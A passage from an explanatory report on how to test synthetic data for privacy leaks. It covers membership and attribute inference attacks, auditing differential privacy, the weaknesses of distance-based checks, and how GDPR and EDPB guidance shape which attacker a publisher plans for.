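The comparison also depends on how well the tester predicts values for outsiders. Francis describes an attack on a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. It seemed to improve guesses by 22% over a crude baseline, but by only 3% when the researchers ran the same attack on people outside the training data. Francis would use a stronger baseline, the best prediction that anyone could make from the real data without the target. Lautraite and colleagues similarly use a baseline learned from separate real records. Such a baseline shows whether the file reveals more than good knowledge of the population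 would, though a real attacker may not have that knowledge.

*Data Reconstruction* (2024), by Edith Cohen and colleagues, formalizes the comparison as Narcissus resiliency, which requires that an attacker's output match the real training data barely more often than it matches a fresh dataset from the same source. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) illustrates this with an image collection in which the Mona Lisa is so common that every large sample contains it. An attacker who produces the Mona Lisa has "reconstructed" a training image, but would have succeeded against any other large sample too.

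Two releases can each pass this test and still reveal a secret when combined. Suppose each patient's record contains a secret bit and a random bit. One file contains the random bit, and another records whether the two bits are equal. An attacker can work out the secret bit only by combining the two files. A hospital that has already released some columns should therefore test a new file against an attacker who has those columns.

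Neither remedy settles whether revealing a general pattern can itself violate someone's privacy. Francis holds that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and are unrelated to those who are. Jayaraman and Evans answer that this is reassuring only if the attacker already knows the pattern. In one of their tests, the attacker picked the 100 hospital patients they judged most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records, the attacker was right about 62% of these patients without the model and 60% with queries to it. With only 50 records, the attacker was right about 24% without the model, 33% with queries and 50% with full access to the model's parameters.

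A poorly informed attacker can learn from a synthetic file in the same way. Better protection of individual records would not prevent this, because the attacker learns from the same general patterns that researchers want the file for. A publisher who considers one of those patterns too harmful to reveal would have to leave out or coarsen the column involved.

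## How the assumed attacker changes the result of a privacy test

The hospital can simulate an attack on its own file before publishing it. The result depends on what the simulated attacker knows and on choices that may seem procedural, such as which patients the hospital picks as targets and whether it draws new training data for every round, so two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same generator.

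### One training set or many

A membership test has many rounds, which must differ in some way. In the game by Stadler and colleagues, the target stays the same while the other 999 records, the randomness in fitting and the synthetic rows change. The result is the target's average risk over the training sets the hospital might have had.

*Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) proposes a dataset-specific test instead. Every round uses the same 999 other records from the real training data. The target record is added in half of the rounds, and a random replacement is added in the other half. Only the added record and the generator's randomness vary between rounds.

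The difference matters for someone like Ben, the 31-year-old who spent 60 days in hospital. About one patient in 1,000 resembles him. Suppose the generator reproduces the number of such patients, and the attacker guesses "in" whenever the 1,000 published rows include one like Ben's.

| Other training patients like Ben | How often this happens | "In" guesses with Ben | "In" guesses without Ben | Advantage |
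|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 63% | 0% | 0.63 |
| One | 37% | 86% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Two | 18% | 95% | 86% | 0.09 |
| Three or more | 8% | 98% or more | 95% or more | 0.03 or less |

A test that redraws the training data gives the average of the last column, 0.34. But the hospital publishes a file from one particular training set, and if nobody else in that set resembles Ben, the attacker's advantage against him is 0.63.

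Guépin and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 records from the Adult census data, using synthpop as the generator and the counting attack from TAPAS. They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC was above 0.8. The average test missed 94% of the records that were high-risk in the dataset-specific test. With BayNet as the generator, it missed 73%. On UK census data, it missed 94% with synthpop and 67% with BayNet.

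These miss rates count only cases where the average test understates the risk, but the test must also overstate it for some people. Among 500 randomly chosen records, the mean AUC was 0.60 in both tests, so the average test gets the overall level about right. It can still be badly wrong about individuals, as the two AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records.

The choice of test also determines whether extra knowledge seems to help the attacker. Guépin and colleagues compared an attacker who had 30,000 disjoint reference records with one who knew the training data except for whether it included the target.

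| Attacker | Mean AUC, average test | Mean AUC, dataset-specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint reference data | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| Knows the training data | 0.636 | 0.792 |

In the average test, the better-informed attacker practised on the same training sets that the test used, but had to use one classifier for all of them. In the dataset-specific test, the attacker could fit the classifier to a single training set. A publisher worried about a well-informed insider would miss most of the risk by running the usual average test.

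The dataset-specific test can overstate how well a poorly informed attacker would do. Its AUC compares scores only among files from this one training set, which amounts to assuming a threshold suited to that set. An attacker who knows only the population would have to pick the threshold without seeing any such files.

### Measuring epsilon

Testing a claim of differential privacy requires an extreme version of the dataset-specific test, in which the attacker knows all but one of the training records and so knows both possible training sets. The tester may also choose the pair of sets that leaks the most information, even if neither resembles real data, because the guarantee covers every pair that differs in one record.

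The attacker's success then gives a lower limit on ε. Take S in the definition to be all the outputs for which the attacker guesses "in". The definition says that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Applying it to the "out" guesses gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Solving both for ε gives

ε ≥ max( ln((TPR − δ) / FPR), ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)) )

Suppose δ is zero and the attacker guesses "in" for 300 of 1,000 files made with the target and 100 of 1,000 made without. These rates give an estimated ε of ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.1. Chance may explain part of the difference, so testers replace the two rates with the ends of their confidence intervals that give the lowest ε, here 27% and 12%. The test then shows, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 0.81. If the publisher had promised ε = 0.5, this result would expose a fault.

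The number of files limits what a test can measure. An attacker who is right about all 2,000 files produces no false positives, but the true false-positive rate could still be almost 0.4%. The test's lower limit on ε therefore cannot exceed 5.6. Showing that ε is at least 10 would take over 80,000 files of each kind, even with a perfect attack.

Houssiau and colleagues used this method in their all-but-one test of MST. The nominal ε was 10, but the measured range was 0.86 to 1.39. They give three possible reasons for the gap. The proof behind the nominal value may overstate the possible leakage. The value may be accurate for the worst pair of training sets but not for this one, which they drew at random from a census. Or a stronger attack might have found more leakage. Their experiment could not show which of these reasons applied, and it was too small to confirm an ε of 10. With 2,500 test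 files, even a perfect attack would have given a lower limit of only about 6.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, tried to close such gaps. They tested six implementations of three private generators and fitted 10,000 generators for each experiment. To make leaks as visible as possible, they used tiny training sets, most with only two records besides the target and some with three columns. In some pairs of training sets, the target appeared once in one and twice in the other. The table shows the measured ε for a nominal value of 4, with a range where the paper gives two figures. Every attacker knew both training sets and the algorithm.

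| Implementation | Attacker has the synthetic file | Attacker also has the parameters | Attacker also alters the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST, NIST competition version | 0 | 2.1 | Not tested |
| MST, SmartNoise library | 0 | 3.1–3.2 | Not tested |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | 2.6 | 3.2–3.4 | Not tested |
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | 4.4 | 4.6 | Not tested |
| DPWGAN, NIST competition version | 0 | Not close to 4 | 2.9–3.0 |

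DPWGAN is a private GAN, and the attacker in the last column replaces the target's contribution to each training step with an artificial one that is easy to detect. No outsider could do this to a hospital, but the attack tests whether the software meets its privacy guarantee, which also covers such an attacker.

The results for MST suggest that a cautious proof explains little of the gap that Houssiau and colleagues found. An attacker with the generator's parameters could show an ε of over 3, close to the promised limit of 4. An attacker with only the synthetic file detected no leaks from the same generator, even on training sets built to expose them. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that either the random draw of rows hides much of what the parameters contain or current attacks on files are weak. Because the attacks may be weak, a measured ε of zero doesn't guarantee that a file leaks nothing.

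The audits also found programming errors. DataSynthesizer's measured ε of 4.6 is above the promised 4, probably because the software processes the training data in ways that the proof does not cover. Another library reused a random seed, which removed the randomness that the guarantee depends on. An older version of DataSynthesizer added too little noise, so the audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the software claimed 1, and 3.92 when it claimed 2. At a claimed 10, the audit missed the same error because it had too few test files to measure such a high value.

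Annamalai and colleagues found a flaw in the DPWGAN code that experts had missed when they reviewed it for the NIST competition. For small values of ε, the number of training steps depended on the exact number of records. With an unusual setting, an attacker could tell from the synthetic file whether the training data had one more or one fewer record.

### Ranges and categories read from the data

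The most common error involved metadata, the list of values each column can take. A private generator needs this list before it can add noise, and some software reads it from the training data.

Suppose the hospital's oldest patient is 97 and the next oldest is 91. The software lists every age up to 97, counts the patients at each age and adds noise to the counts. Because of the noise, the published file may include a few artificial patients aged 92 to 96. Without the 97-year-old, the list would end at 91. An attacker who knows the other patients and finds an artificial 94-year-old can therefore be certain, despite the noise, that the 97-year-old was in the training data.

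Stadler and colleagues found this error when they attacked implementations of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN with ε = 0.1. The attacker's advantage should not exceed about 0.1 at that setting, but it was above 0.9 against two of the five outliers from the Texas hospital data. They then changed the software to take its metadata from a separate source, which for Texas was the published data description and records from another year. After this, the attacker's advantage was within the limit for most outliers. They suggest that the exceptions may come from further errors or from similarities between the metadata source and the training data.

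Despite the warning, Annamalai and colleagues found the same error in four of their six implementations, including the version of PrivBayes that Stadler and colleagues had reported. In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025), an attacker had near-perfect success against two private generators with ε = 1 whenever the software read the value ranges directly from the data.

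The target in that experiment had a value outside the range of everyone else's. Tests on typical patients would have missed the error, because removing one of them changes neither the ranges nor the categories. A tester who picks targets at random could therefore approve software that completely exposes the oldest patient.

The best remedy is to take categories and ranges from a source independent of the patients, such as an official codebook of diagnoses or a fixed age range of 0 to 110. Stadler and colleagues doubt that many publishers have a suitable outside source, since people often share synthetic data because the original is unique. A publisher without one can estimate the ranges with added noise, which uses some of the privacy budget. According to *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), this reduced attacks to random guessing and made the synthetic data 2.5% to 8% less useful on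 average.

### How many of the targets are members

In most tests, half the people on the attacker's list of targets are members, meaning that their records are in the training data. A real list may contain far fewer members. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, consider an attacker whose list is a random sample from the same population of N people as the n training records. On average, a fraction n/N of the people on that list are members. For the hospital, with 1,000 patients from a population of 100,000, the fraction is 1%.

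This fraction determines how far an attacker can trust a guess of "in". If π is the share of targets who are members,

share of "in" guesses that are correct = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

The table shows this for an attack with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%, used on a list of 10,000 people.

| Members on the list | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Correct "in" guesses |
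|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 100 | 94% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| 10% | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 20 | 495 | 4% |

The attack and the file are the same in every row. In a test with even odds, four out of five accusations would be correct, but if an insurer tried the attack on a random list of people from the region, 96% of its accusations would be wrong. The top row shows that a test with even odds can also understate the risk, because an attacker who saw ambulances outside the hospital could compile a list on which most people were patients.

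El Emam and colleagues simulated attacks on four large datasets, treating each as a whole population. They scored the attacks with F1, which combines the share of "in" guesses that were correct with the share of members found. A privacy test gave the same score as the simulated attack only when the share of members among its test records was n/N, the fraction of the population in the training data. With the usual share of 50%, the score could be far off.

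Their simulations support this rule, but they are much weaker evidence that the files were safe. With 5,000 training records from the Ontario COVID-19 data, the attack's F1 was 0.105, compared with 0.104 for calling everyone a member. The attack counted a target as a member if some synthetic row differed from it in at most five columns. This table has only six columns, so almost everyone matched, regardless of how much the generator had leaked.

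A publisher also has to decide which population to use to estimate the risk. El Emam and colleagues tested synthetic versions of seven cancer trials and took the participants of similar trials as the population. One trial included 773 of the 1,310 people in its population, or 59%, and another included 370 of 58,381, or 0.6%. The population might be much larger for an attacker who knows only that a neighbour has cancer. Overestimating the population makes the risk look too low, so El Emam and colleagues recommend using the smaller figure when in doubt.

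An attacker may be certain about one person even when most accusations are wrong. Suppose one of the 20 members flagged in the bottom row has a diagnosis that appears in the synthetic file and that nobody else in the region has. The attacker can be sure about this patient and ignore the other 514 people. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes average risk, not the worst case. A tester has to look at individual targets, or at least the highest scores, to find such patients.

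### Why distance checks describe no attacker

Many publishers measure how close the synthetic rows are to the training records instead of simulating an attack. They usually use the distance to closest record (DCR). The publisher finds the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training record, then does the same for a holdout set of real records that the generator never saw. The file passes if the 5th percentile of the synthetic distances is at least as large as that of the holdout distances. Similar checks count exact copies, or compare the distance to the nearest record with the distance to the second nearest.

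*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) found similarity checks or related filters at all twelve synthetic data companies it examined. Six of them did not offer differential privacy. The checks don't model any attacker. They require the training data, which an attacker doesn't have, and they never compare a synthetic dataset made with a person's record to one made without it.

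Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed files that pass the checks and still expose people:

- A publisher releases the holdout set itself as the "synthetic" file. The two sets of distances are then identical, so the file passes, even though it consists entirely of real private records.
- A publisher releases every outlier in the training data with tiny changes, and adds a huge number of identical, harmless rows. The outliers make up so little of the file that they don't affect the 5th percentile, and the tiny changes mean that there are no exact copies.
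- A publisher deletes every synthetic row that is too close to a training record. If an attacker sees enough of the remaining rows, the gaps show where the isolated training records are.

The third example requires far more rows than a typical static release contains, but the first two work with a single file. Distance checks can also fail harmless files. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that when real records lie close together, synthetic rows will be close to them even if no single person's data influenced the generator.

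A real generator might never produce files as contrived as these, so Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary ones in *The DCR Delusion*. They paired each of three generators with each of three datasets and attacked 100 unusual people per combination. In seven of the nine combinations, every file passed all the distance checks. In most combinations, the attacks still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the targets, and above 0.8 for some. The files that BayNet generated from UK census data failed the checks 12% of the time, but attacks on the files that passed were just as successful.

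The leakage extended beyond unusual people. For BayNet and the Adult data, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every file had passed. They used the dataset-specific test, so these figures describe the risk in this training set.

Distance checks can miss evidence that a record was used in training. In the Adult data, only one person's native country is "Holland-Netherlands". The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files when CTGAN trained on that person's record, and never when it trained without it. An attacker would need only to search the file for the country. But the distance checks passed every file, because the rows containing the country differed from the person's record in other columns and were not even the closest rows to it.

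Results from Yao and colleagues give little support to ranking generators by average distance, which some researchers do on the view that a larger distance means better privacy. If that view were right, attacks would succeed less often as the distance grows, so the correlation would be negative. Across ten files from each of two diffusion models, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.47. The largest is positive, and with only ten files it could easily be chance.

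Distance is also a weak basis for a membership attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tested private generators, the counting attack exposed violations in 16 of 24 experiments. An attack based on the nearest synthetic row found violations in only seven of those 16. In the other nine, its AUC was near 0.5, while the counting attack's was at least 0.95.

A failed distance check is a useful warning because it can reveal wholesale copying, but a passed check gives little information about the risk to individual patients. The expert panel in the consensus reported by Pilgram and colleagues discouraged measures of similarity between records and recommended that testers start by describing the attacker. It also recommended testing differentially private files in the same way as others, unless ε is close to zero.

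### Cheaper tests that keep a comparison

Distance checks are popular because they take little computation. The full attack by Yao and colleagues used 1,000 practice generators and 1,000 test generators for each target. Two recent methods need only one or two generator fits and still compare people inside the training data with people outside it.

In ReMIA, the two-generator test by Scassola and colleagues, a classifier learns to tell two synthetic files apart and then guesses which generator trained on each real record. The two training sets can share records, so a publisher does not have to halve its data. The hospital could put 600 of its 1,000 records in a shared set and 200 in each of two other sets, A and B. One generator would train on the shared set plus A and the other on the shared set plus B, so each would have 800 records. The classifier is a neural network deliberately trained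 past the point of overfitting, until its AUC on the synthetic rows reaches 0.99. Its AUC on the 400 real records in A and B is the ReMIA score.

Scassola and colleagues report that ReMIA is about as sensitive as the best membership attacks. They work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data software, and their experiments include its generator. The score is an average over all the targets, so it could miss a patient like the person from the Netherlands. With 200 records in each set, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.03. Making A and B larger would give a more precise score, but each generator would then train on fewer of the hospital's records.

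*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy test that needs only one synthetic text dataset. The publisher randomly splits its users into a training group and a holdout group and generates text from the training group's data. It then searches the synthetic text for details that are rare in the real data, such as a phone number that belongs to only one user. Some of these details will belong to people in the holdout group, whose data the generator never used, and Amin and colleagues call these matches phantoms. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were phantoms.

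Phantoms can occur because a model has learned the format of local phone numbers, or because the person's details were in the web data it was trained on before the publisher fine-tuned it. The publisher can measure leakage by how much more often matches occur for the training group than for the holdout group. If the groups are equally large and the text contains 60 phone numbers from the training group and 55 from the holdout group, training on those users' data explains only about five matches. Amin and colleagues turn this excess into a lower limit on ε without fitting a second generator. The limit covers only the kinds of detail the publisher chose to search for.

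## Which attacker a publisher should plan for

A synthetic file can withstand an attack by an insurer with 10,000 outside records and still expose a patient to a clinic that supplied part of the training data. A hospital in the EU therefore has to decide which attackers to consider before it can call its file anonymous. The decision matters legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data.

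### The legal test

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data are personal if someone could use them to identify a person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. Relevant factors include the cost and time needed, the available technology and how it is developing. The test does not specify a standard attacker or how many reference records to assume.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied the same test on 4 September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that dealt with the failure, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. Such data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", according to the Court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23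 P* (2025). The comments were personal data for the SRB, but might not be for Deloitte.

The full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, attaches two conditions. Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding or to identify the writers in any other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court also repeated that a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality because the law forbids using that means or using it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. The dispute was about the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data, which depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected the comments.

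The idea that data can be anonymous for one recipient is little help to a hospital that posts a file online. According to the judgment, if a publisher gives data to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone, the data are personal for those people and, indirectly, for the publisher. The same applies when a recipient passes the data on. The hospital must therefore consider everyone who might download the file, including the insurer and the clinic.

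### Guidance from regulators

The ruling concerned real comments, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, applies the same test to synthetic data in a draft from July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list possible attackers, including rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies, criminals and intelligence agencies. A publisher does not have to consider all of them in every case.

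An attack can succeed under the draft even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be confident enough to single that person out and treat them differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack doesn't count because the attacker infers the salaries of all employees in an organisation, gets one right and cannot tell which. A publisher should therefore examine an attacker's most confident guesses, not only the AUC.

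Inferences from general patterns don't count either. The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on a person's own record by producing the data once with that record and once without it. This is close to the dataset-specific membership test, and the hospital would likewise have to repeat it many times, because two files from the same generator also differ by chance.

The EDPB generally lets publishers assume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition for this purpose, and can only supplement technical protection. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

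In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses a "motivated intruder" test. As Ganev and De Cristofaro describe it, the publisher imagines a competent, motivated person with appropriate resources trying to identify individuals, and must reduce the risk to a "sufficiently remote level". Because the test assumes motivation, the publisher doesn't have to judge whether anyone would bother to attack. The test does not define "appropriate resources" for reference data, so Ganev and De Cristofaro supply attacks that range from those using only the release and outside records to those with full access to the generator.

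EU law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package outlined in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the kind of coding that the SRB used. This agreement is their opening position for negotiations with the European Parliament and is not law.

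### Is strong reference data realistic?

People want synthetic data most where real data are hard to get. If researchers could easily find 10,000 similar patient records, they could often use those instead. An attacker faces the same shortage, so a test that gives the attacker a large, well-matched reference set may not represent any real attacker.

Two researchers at the risk-management company DNV defend a realistic standard in *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview for SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data. Vibeke Binz Vallevik says it is "not meaningful to assume access to all possible data". She and her colleague Serena Elizabeth Marshall would judge an attacker by opportunity (what information the attacker can reach), motivation (what re-identification is worth to them) and effort (how much time, money and skill it takes).

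Planning for a stronger attacker also has drawbacks. Marshall says that legal uncertainty already makes institutions hesitant to share synthetic data. A publisher who adds noise to stop an unlikely attack also makes the file less useful. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that differential privacy usually distorts the data most for outliers and small groups. In a rare-disease file, those may be the patients researchers most want to study.

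One reason to assume a strong attacker is that a publisher cannot recall a released file. Reference data that no attacker has today may leak, go on sale or appear in another hospital's release. If, for example, there is a 3% chance each year that a comparable set of records becomes available, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The EDPB warns that identification risk usually grows with time and recommends safety margins for future leaks. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and to speed up the search for scattered public information.

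Assuming a strong attacker also gives an upper estimate of the privacy risk. If a publisher shows that even someone with nearly all the training records learns little, it does not have to predict which data attackers will obtain. Differential privacy with a small ε gives stronger assurance that such an attacker learns little than a failed attack does.

The two sides disagree only partly about motivation. The EDPB cautions against relying on a "lack of motivation", since motives are hard to measure and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. But it lets a publisher weigh the value of the information against the cost of obtaining it. A hospital could therefore argue that an attack would cost far more than its results are worth to anyone, but not simply that nobody is interested.

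When comparable records are scarce, a publisher can reasonably doubt that a stranger has a large reference set disjoint from the training data, but scarcity doesn't mean that nobody has useful records. The clinics that supplied the training data often hold comparable records, and they know which of them were used for training. A few records can also be enough if the disorder is rare, and some attacks on people whose records are unlike anyone else's need no reference records.

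The upper-estimate argument is limited because a bad result against a very strong attacker is hard to interpret. Suppose an attack on the hospital's file works only for someone who knows 999 of the 1,000 patients. This shows that the file depends on the last patient's record, but nobody outside the hospital may ever know that much. To address this problem, the EDPB offers two assessments. In the simplified one, the publisher ignores differences between recipients and asks whether anyone could identify a person by any reasonable means. If the data pass, the publisher can treat them as anonymous. Otherwise, the publisher can move to a contextual assessment of what each likely recipient could do in practice.

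A hospital can turn this into a series of tests that start with an attacker who knows all but one record, then take away most of the training records, then the rest, and finally the outside reference data. The aim is to find the least knowledge with which an attack still succeeds. If 10,000 outside records are enough, the hospital should not publish, because the insurer already has them. If the attack needs 900 labelled training records and no contributor holds more than 250, the hospital has a reasonable case for publishing, provided it also considers contributors who pool their data.

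A publisher should plan for the best-informed attacker who could plausibly appear while the information is still sensitive. Today's typical attacker is too weak a standard for a file that will stay online for decades. The assumption that an attacker knows every record but one is best kept for stress tests.

### Judging the generator as well as the file

In January 2026, Ganev and De Cristofaro argued that publishers and regulators should assess the trained generator and all the datasets it could produce, because the generator processes the personal data and may memorise some of it. Regulators usually ask only whether a particular dataset is anonymous, but a favourable test of one dataset is weak evidence about the next one from the same generator.

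They match each of three risks that regulators use to assess anonymity with a type of attack:

| Risk | Meaning | Attack used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Isolating one person from the others | Comparing the generator's behaviour with and without a record |
| Linkability | Connecting records or datasets about a person | Membership inference |
| Inference | Deducing a person's hidden value | Attribute inference |

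They conclude that synthetic data need a further privacy mechanism to be sufficiently anonymous, and that differential privacy can provide it if properly applied. They do not name a safe value of ε, but report that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. At the upper end of that range, the guarantee alone does not rule out almost perfect attacks, so describing synthetic data as differentially private is not enough to show that they are legally anonymous.

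There is a strong case for judging the generator when a portal or product lets users draw their own rows. But the publisher of a static release need not always assume that an attacker can query the generator or obtain its weights. The legal test concerns means that people are reasonably likely to have, and an outsider cannot query a generator that the hospital has deleted. Keeping the generator does not always add much risk either. A thief who breaks into the hospital's server may find the patient records next to it, and would then not need the parameters. A stolen generator matters more when it is stored apart from the real records, such as on a software vendor's server.

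Nobody can measure one patient's influence from a single file. The EDPB's comparison with and without a person's record requires the publisher to run the algorithm again. A hospital should therefore test the procedure that made the file, but decide whether to publish based on what recipients can access. That decision is easier to defend if the hospital generates all the rows it will need and then deletes the generator.

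### Three releases

The following table gives a starting point for three kinds of static release.

| Release | Plausible access | Plausible reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Public census sample | File and algorithm | Large samples from the same population, sometimes with unlabelled overlap; earlier releases with some of the same columns |
| Rare-disease registry shared with contributing hospitals | File and algorithm | Each hospital's own training records, labelled; few comparable records elsewhere |
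| Genomic cohort | File and probably the algorithm | Public variant frequencies, the target's genome and relatives' genomes |

### A public census sample

Suppose a statistics office fits a generator to a sample of census records and publishes a synthetic file. The office will probably publish its method, so it should assume the attacker has algorithm access. It needs to plan for query access only if it also runs a service that generates rows on request.

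The argument that reference data is scarce hardly applies here. Surveys and older censuses cover the same population, and the office may have released real records from the same census. If it published a random sample of 500,000 people, about 5,000 of them would also be in the training data. The attacker couldn't tell which ones, but they would make up only 1% of the reference data, too little to weaken a density comparison much.

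Membership is not very sensitive, because nearly everyone takes part in a census and being in a random 1% sample reveals nothing embarrassing. Attribute inference matters more. A landlord may know a tenant's age, household and occupation, and want to learn about a disability. The office should also check what it has already released about the same people. An earlier file that left out disability could give an attacker all the other columns, which the linear reconstruction attack needs.

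The office is unusually well placed to test for these attackers because it holds records for the other 9.9 million people. It can give a simulated attacker a large disjoint reference set without removing anyone from the training data. Differential privacy is also more practical with 100,000 training records than with a few hundred, but small communities remain difficult to handle. Ganev and De Cristofaro recount that noise in the US census distorted these communities' counts the most, which raised concerns about unfair funding.

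### A rare-disease registry

Suppose six hospitals contribute 300 patients to a registry, which sends each hospital a synthetic file of 300 rows. Outsiders probably have little comparable data and may never see the file. But each hospital knows which of its own patients are in the training data. The hospitals may also help run the registry, and so know which algorithm generated the files.

Three patients in the registry have a particular mutation, and one of them has kidney failure. A hospital treats the other two. If the generator reproduces combinations of values at their true frequency and never invents new ones, the mutation and kidney failure have a 63% chance of appearing together in at least one of the 300 synthetic rows. An outsider who sees such a row and knows the names of all three patients has a one-in-three chance of picking the right person. The hospital can rule out its own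 two patients and be certain about the third. A generator that mixes values from different patients would make this inference less reliable.

Two of the EDPB's examples show why the recipients matter. In one, a research institute holds a table of patients and concludes that no likely recipient would know who is in it, because the institute did not treat the patients and no record exists of whom the table includes. In the other, a hospital sends records to an independent institute, and the EDPB specifies that the data will never return to the hospital. A registry that sends synthetic data back to its contributors cannot use either argument.

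The registry could reply that doctors have a duty of confidentiality and no reason to investigate another hospital's patients. A deliberate attack by a hospital is unlikely under the general assumption that people obey the law. But the duty does less to prevent a doctor from recognising a patient by accident, and the assumption is hard to apply to a rogue employee or to a thief who obtains both the synthetic file and one hospital's records.

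The registry should test its file once for each of the six contributing hospitals, simulating an attacker who holds all of that hospital's records and tries to learn about patients from the other five. It should then repeat the test for pairs of hospitals that already share patients or computer systems. If the tests show a serious leak, the registry could merge rare mutations into broader groups, or give the synthetic file only to researchers with no link to the contributors. Limiting access to the contributors would keep out strangers but admit the best-informed attackers.

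### A genomic cohort

An attacker needs a person's genetic information to infer whether they belong to a genomic cohort (a group of volunteers whose health researchers follow over time). Most strangers lack this information, but a testing company, a laboratory or a relative may have it. A genome remains useful for identifying a person throughout their life, so the argument that a release cannot be recalled is stronger for genomes than for hospital charges or lengths of stay.

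Relatives make the attacker's reference data hard to limit. Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'* that even if a publisher excludes relatives as recipients of a dataset, their genetic information can still be used to identify someone. The publisher must therefore consider whether a recipient could find, for example, a cousin's genome on a genealogy website.

An attacker could use a relative's genome in place of the target's in Homer and colleagues' comparison between a person, a DNA mixture and a reference population. A parent or full sibling shares about half of the target's genetic variation, so in a simple comparison their genome would give about half the signal at each position, with the same noise. The attacker would then need about four times as many independent positions to be equally certain. A file with hundreds of thousands of positions may contain enough, though neighbouring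 positions are often inherited together and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Variant frequencies for the right ancestry are easier to find for some populations than for others. But the scarcity of data does not reliably protect people in little-studied populations, because an attacker who uses poorly matched frequencies may accuse the wrong people.

Researchers have begun to test synthetic genomes against a real cohort, the Canadian Partnership for Tomorrow's Health (CanPath), which is Canada's largest population health cohort. *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (Marra, 2026) describes a study by Reem Al-Saidi, a collaboration between CanPath and the University of Windsor, and concludes that privacy "has to be proven, not assumed". *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026) reported in November that a generator called HAPNEST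 produced the genomes. Marra's conclusion applies to any cohort, but a risk measured in one cohort would not automatically carry over to another with a different generator, size or mix of ancestries.

Better protection may be hard to combine with useful data. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that differentially private generators may not yet perform acceptably where very little risk is tolerable, as with genomic data. A publisher may then have to restrict the file to approved researchers on a secure system. This would make it much harder for someone with a relative's genome to run the comparison, which anyone could try at any time with a public download.

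A publisher that tests its own cohort's file must also keep families together when it divides people into members and non-members. If one sibling is in the training data and the other is used as a non-member, the non-member will score partly like a member. This will raise the measured false-alarm rate and make the attack look weaker than it is.
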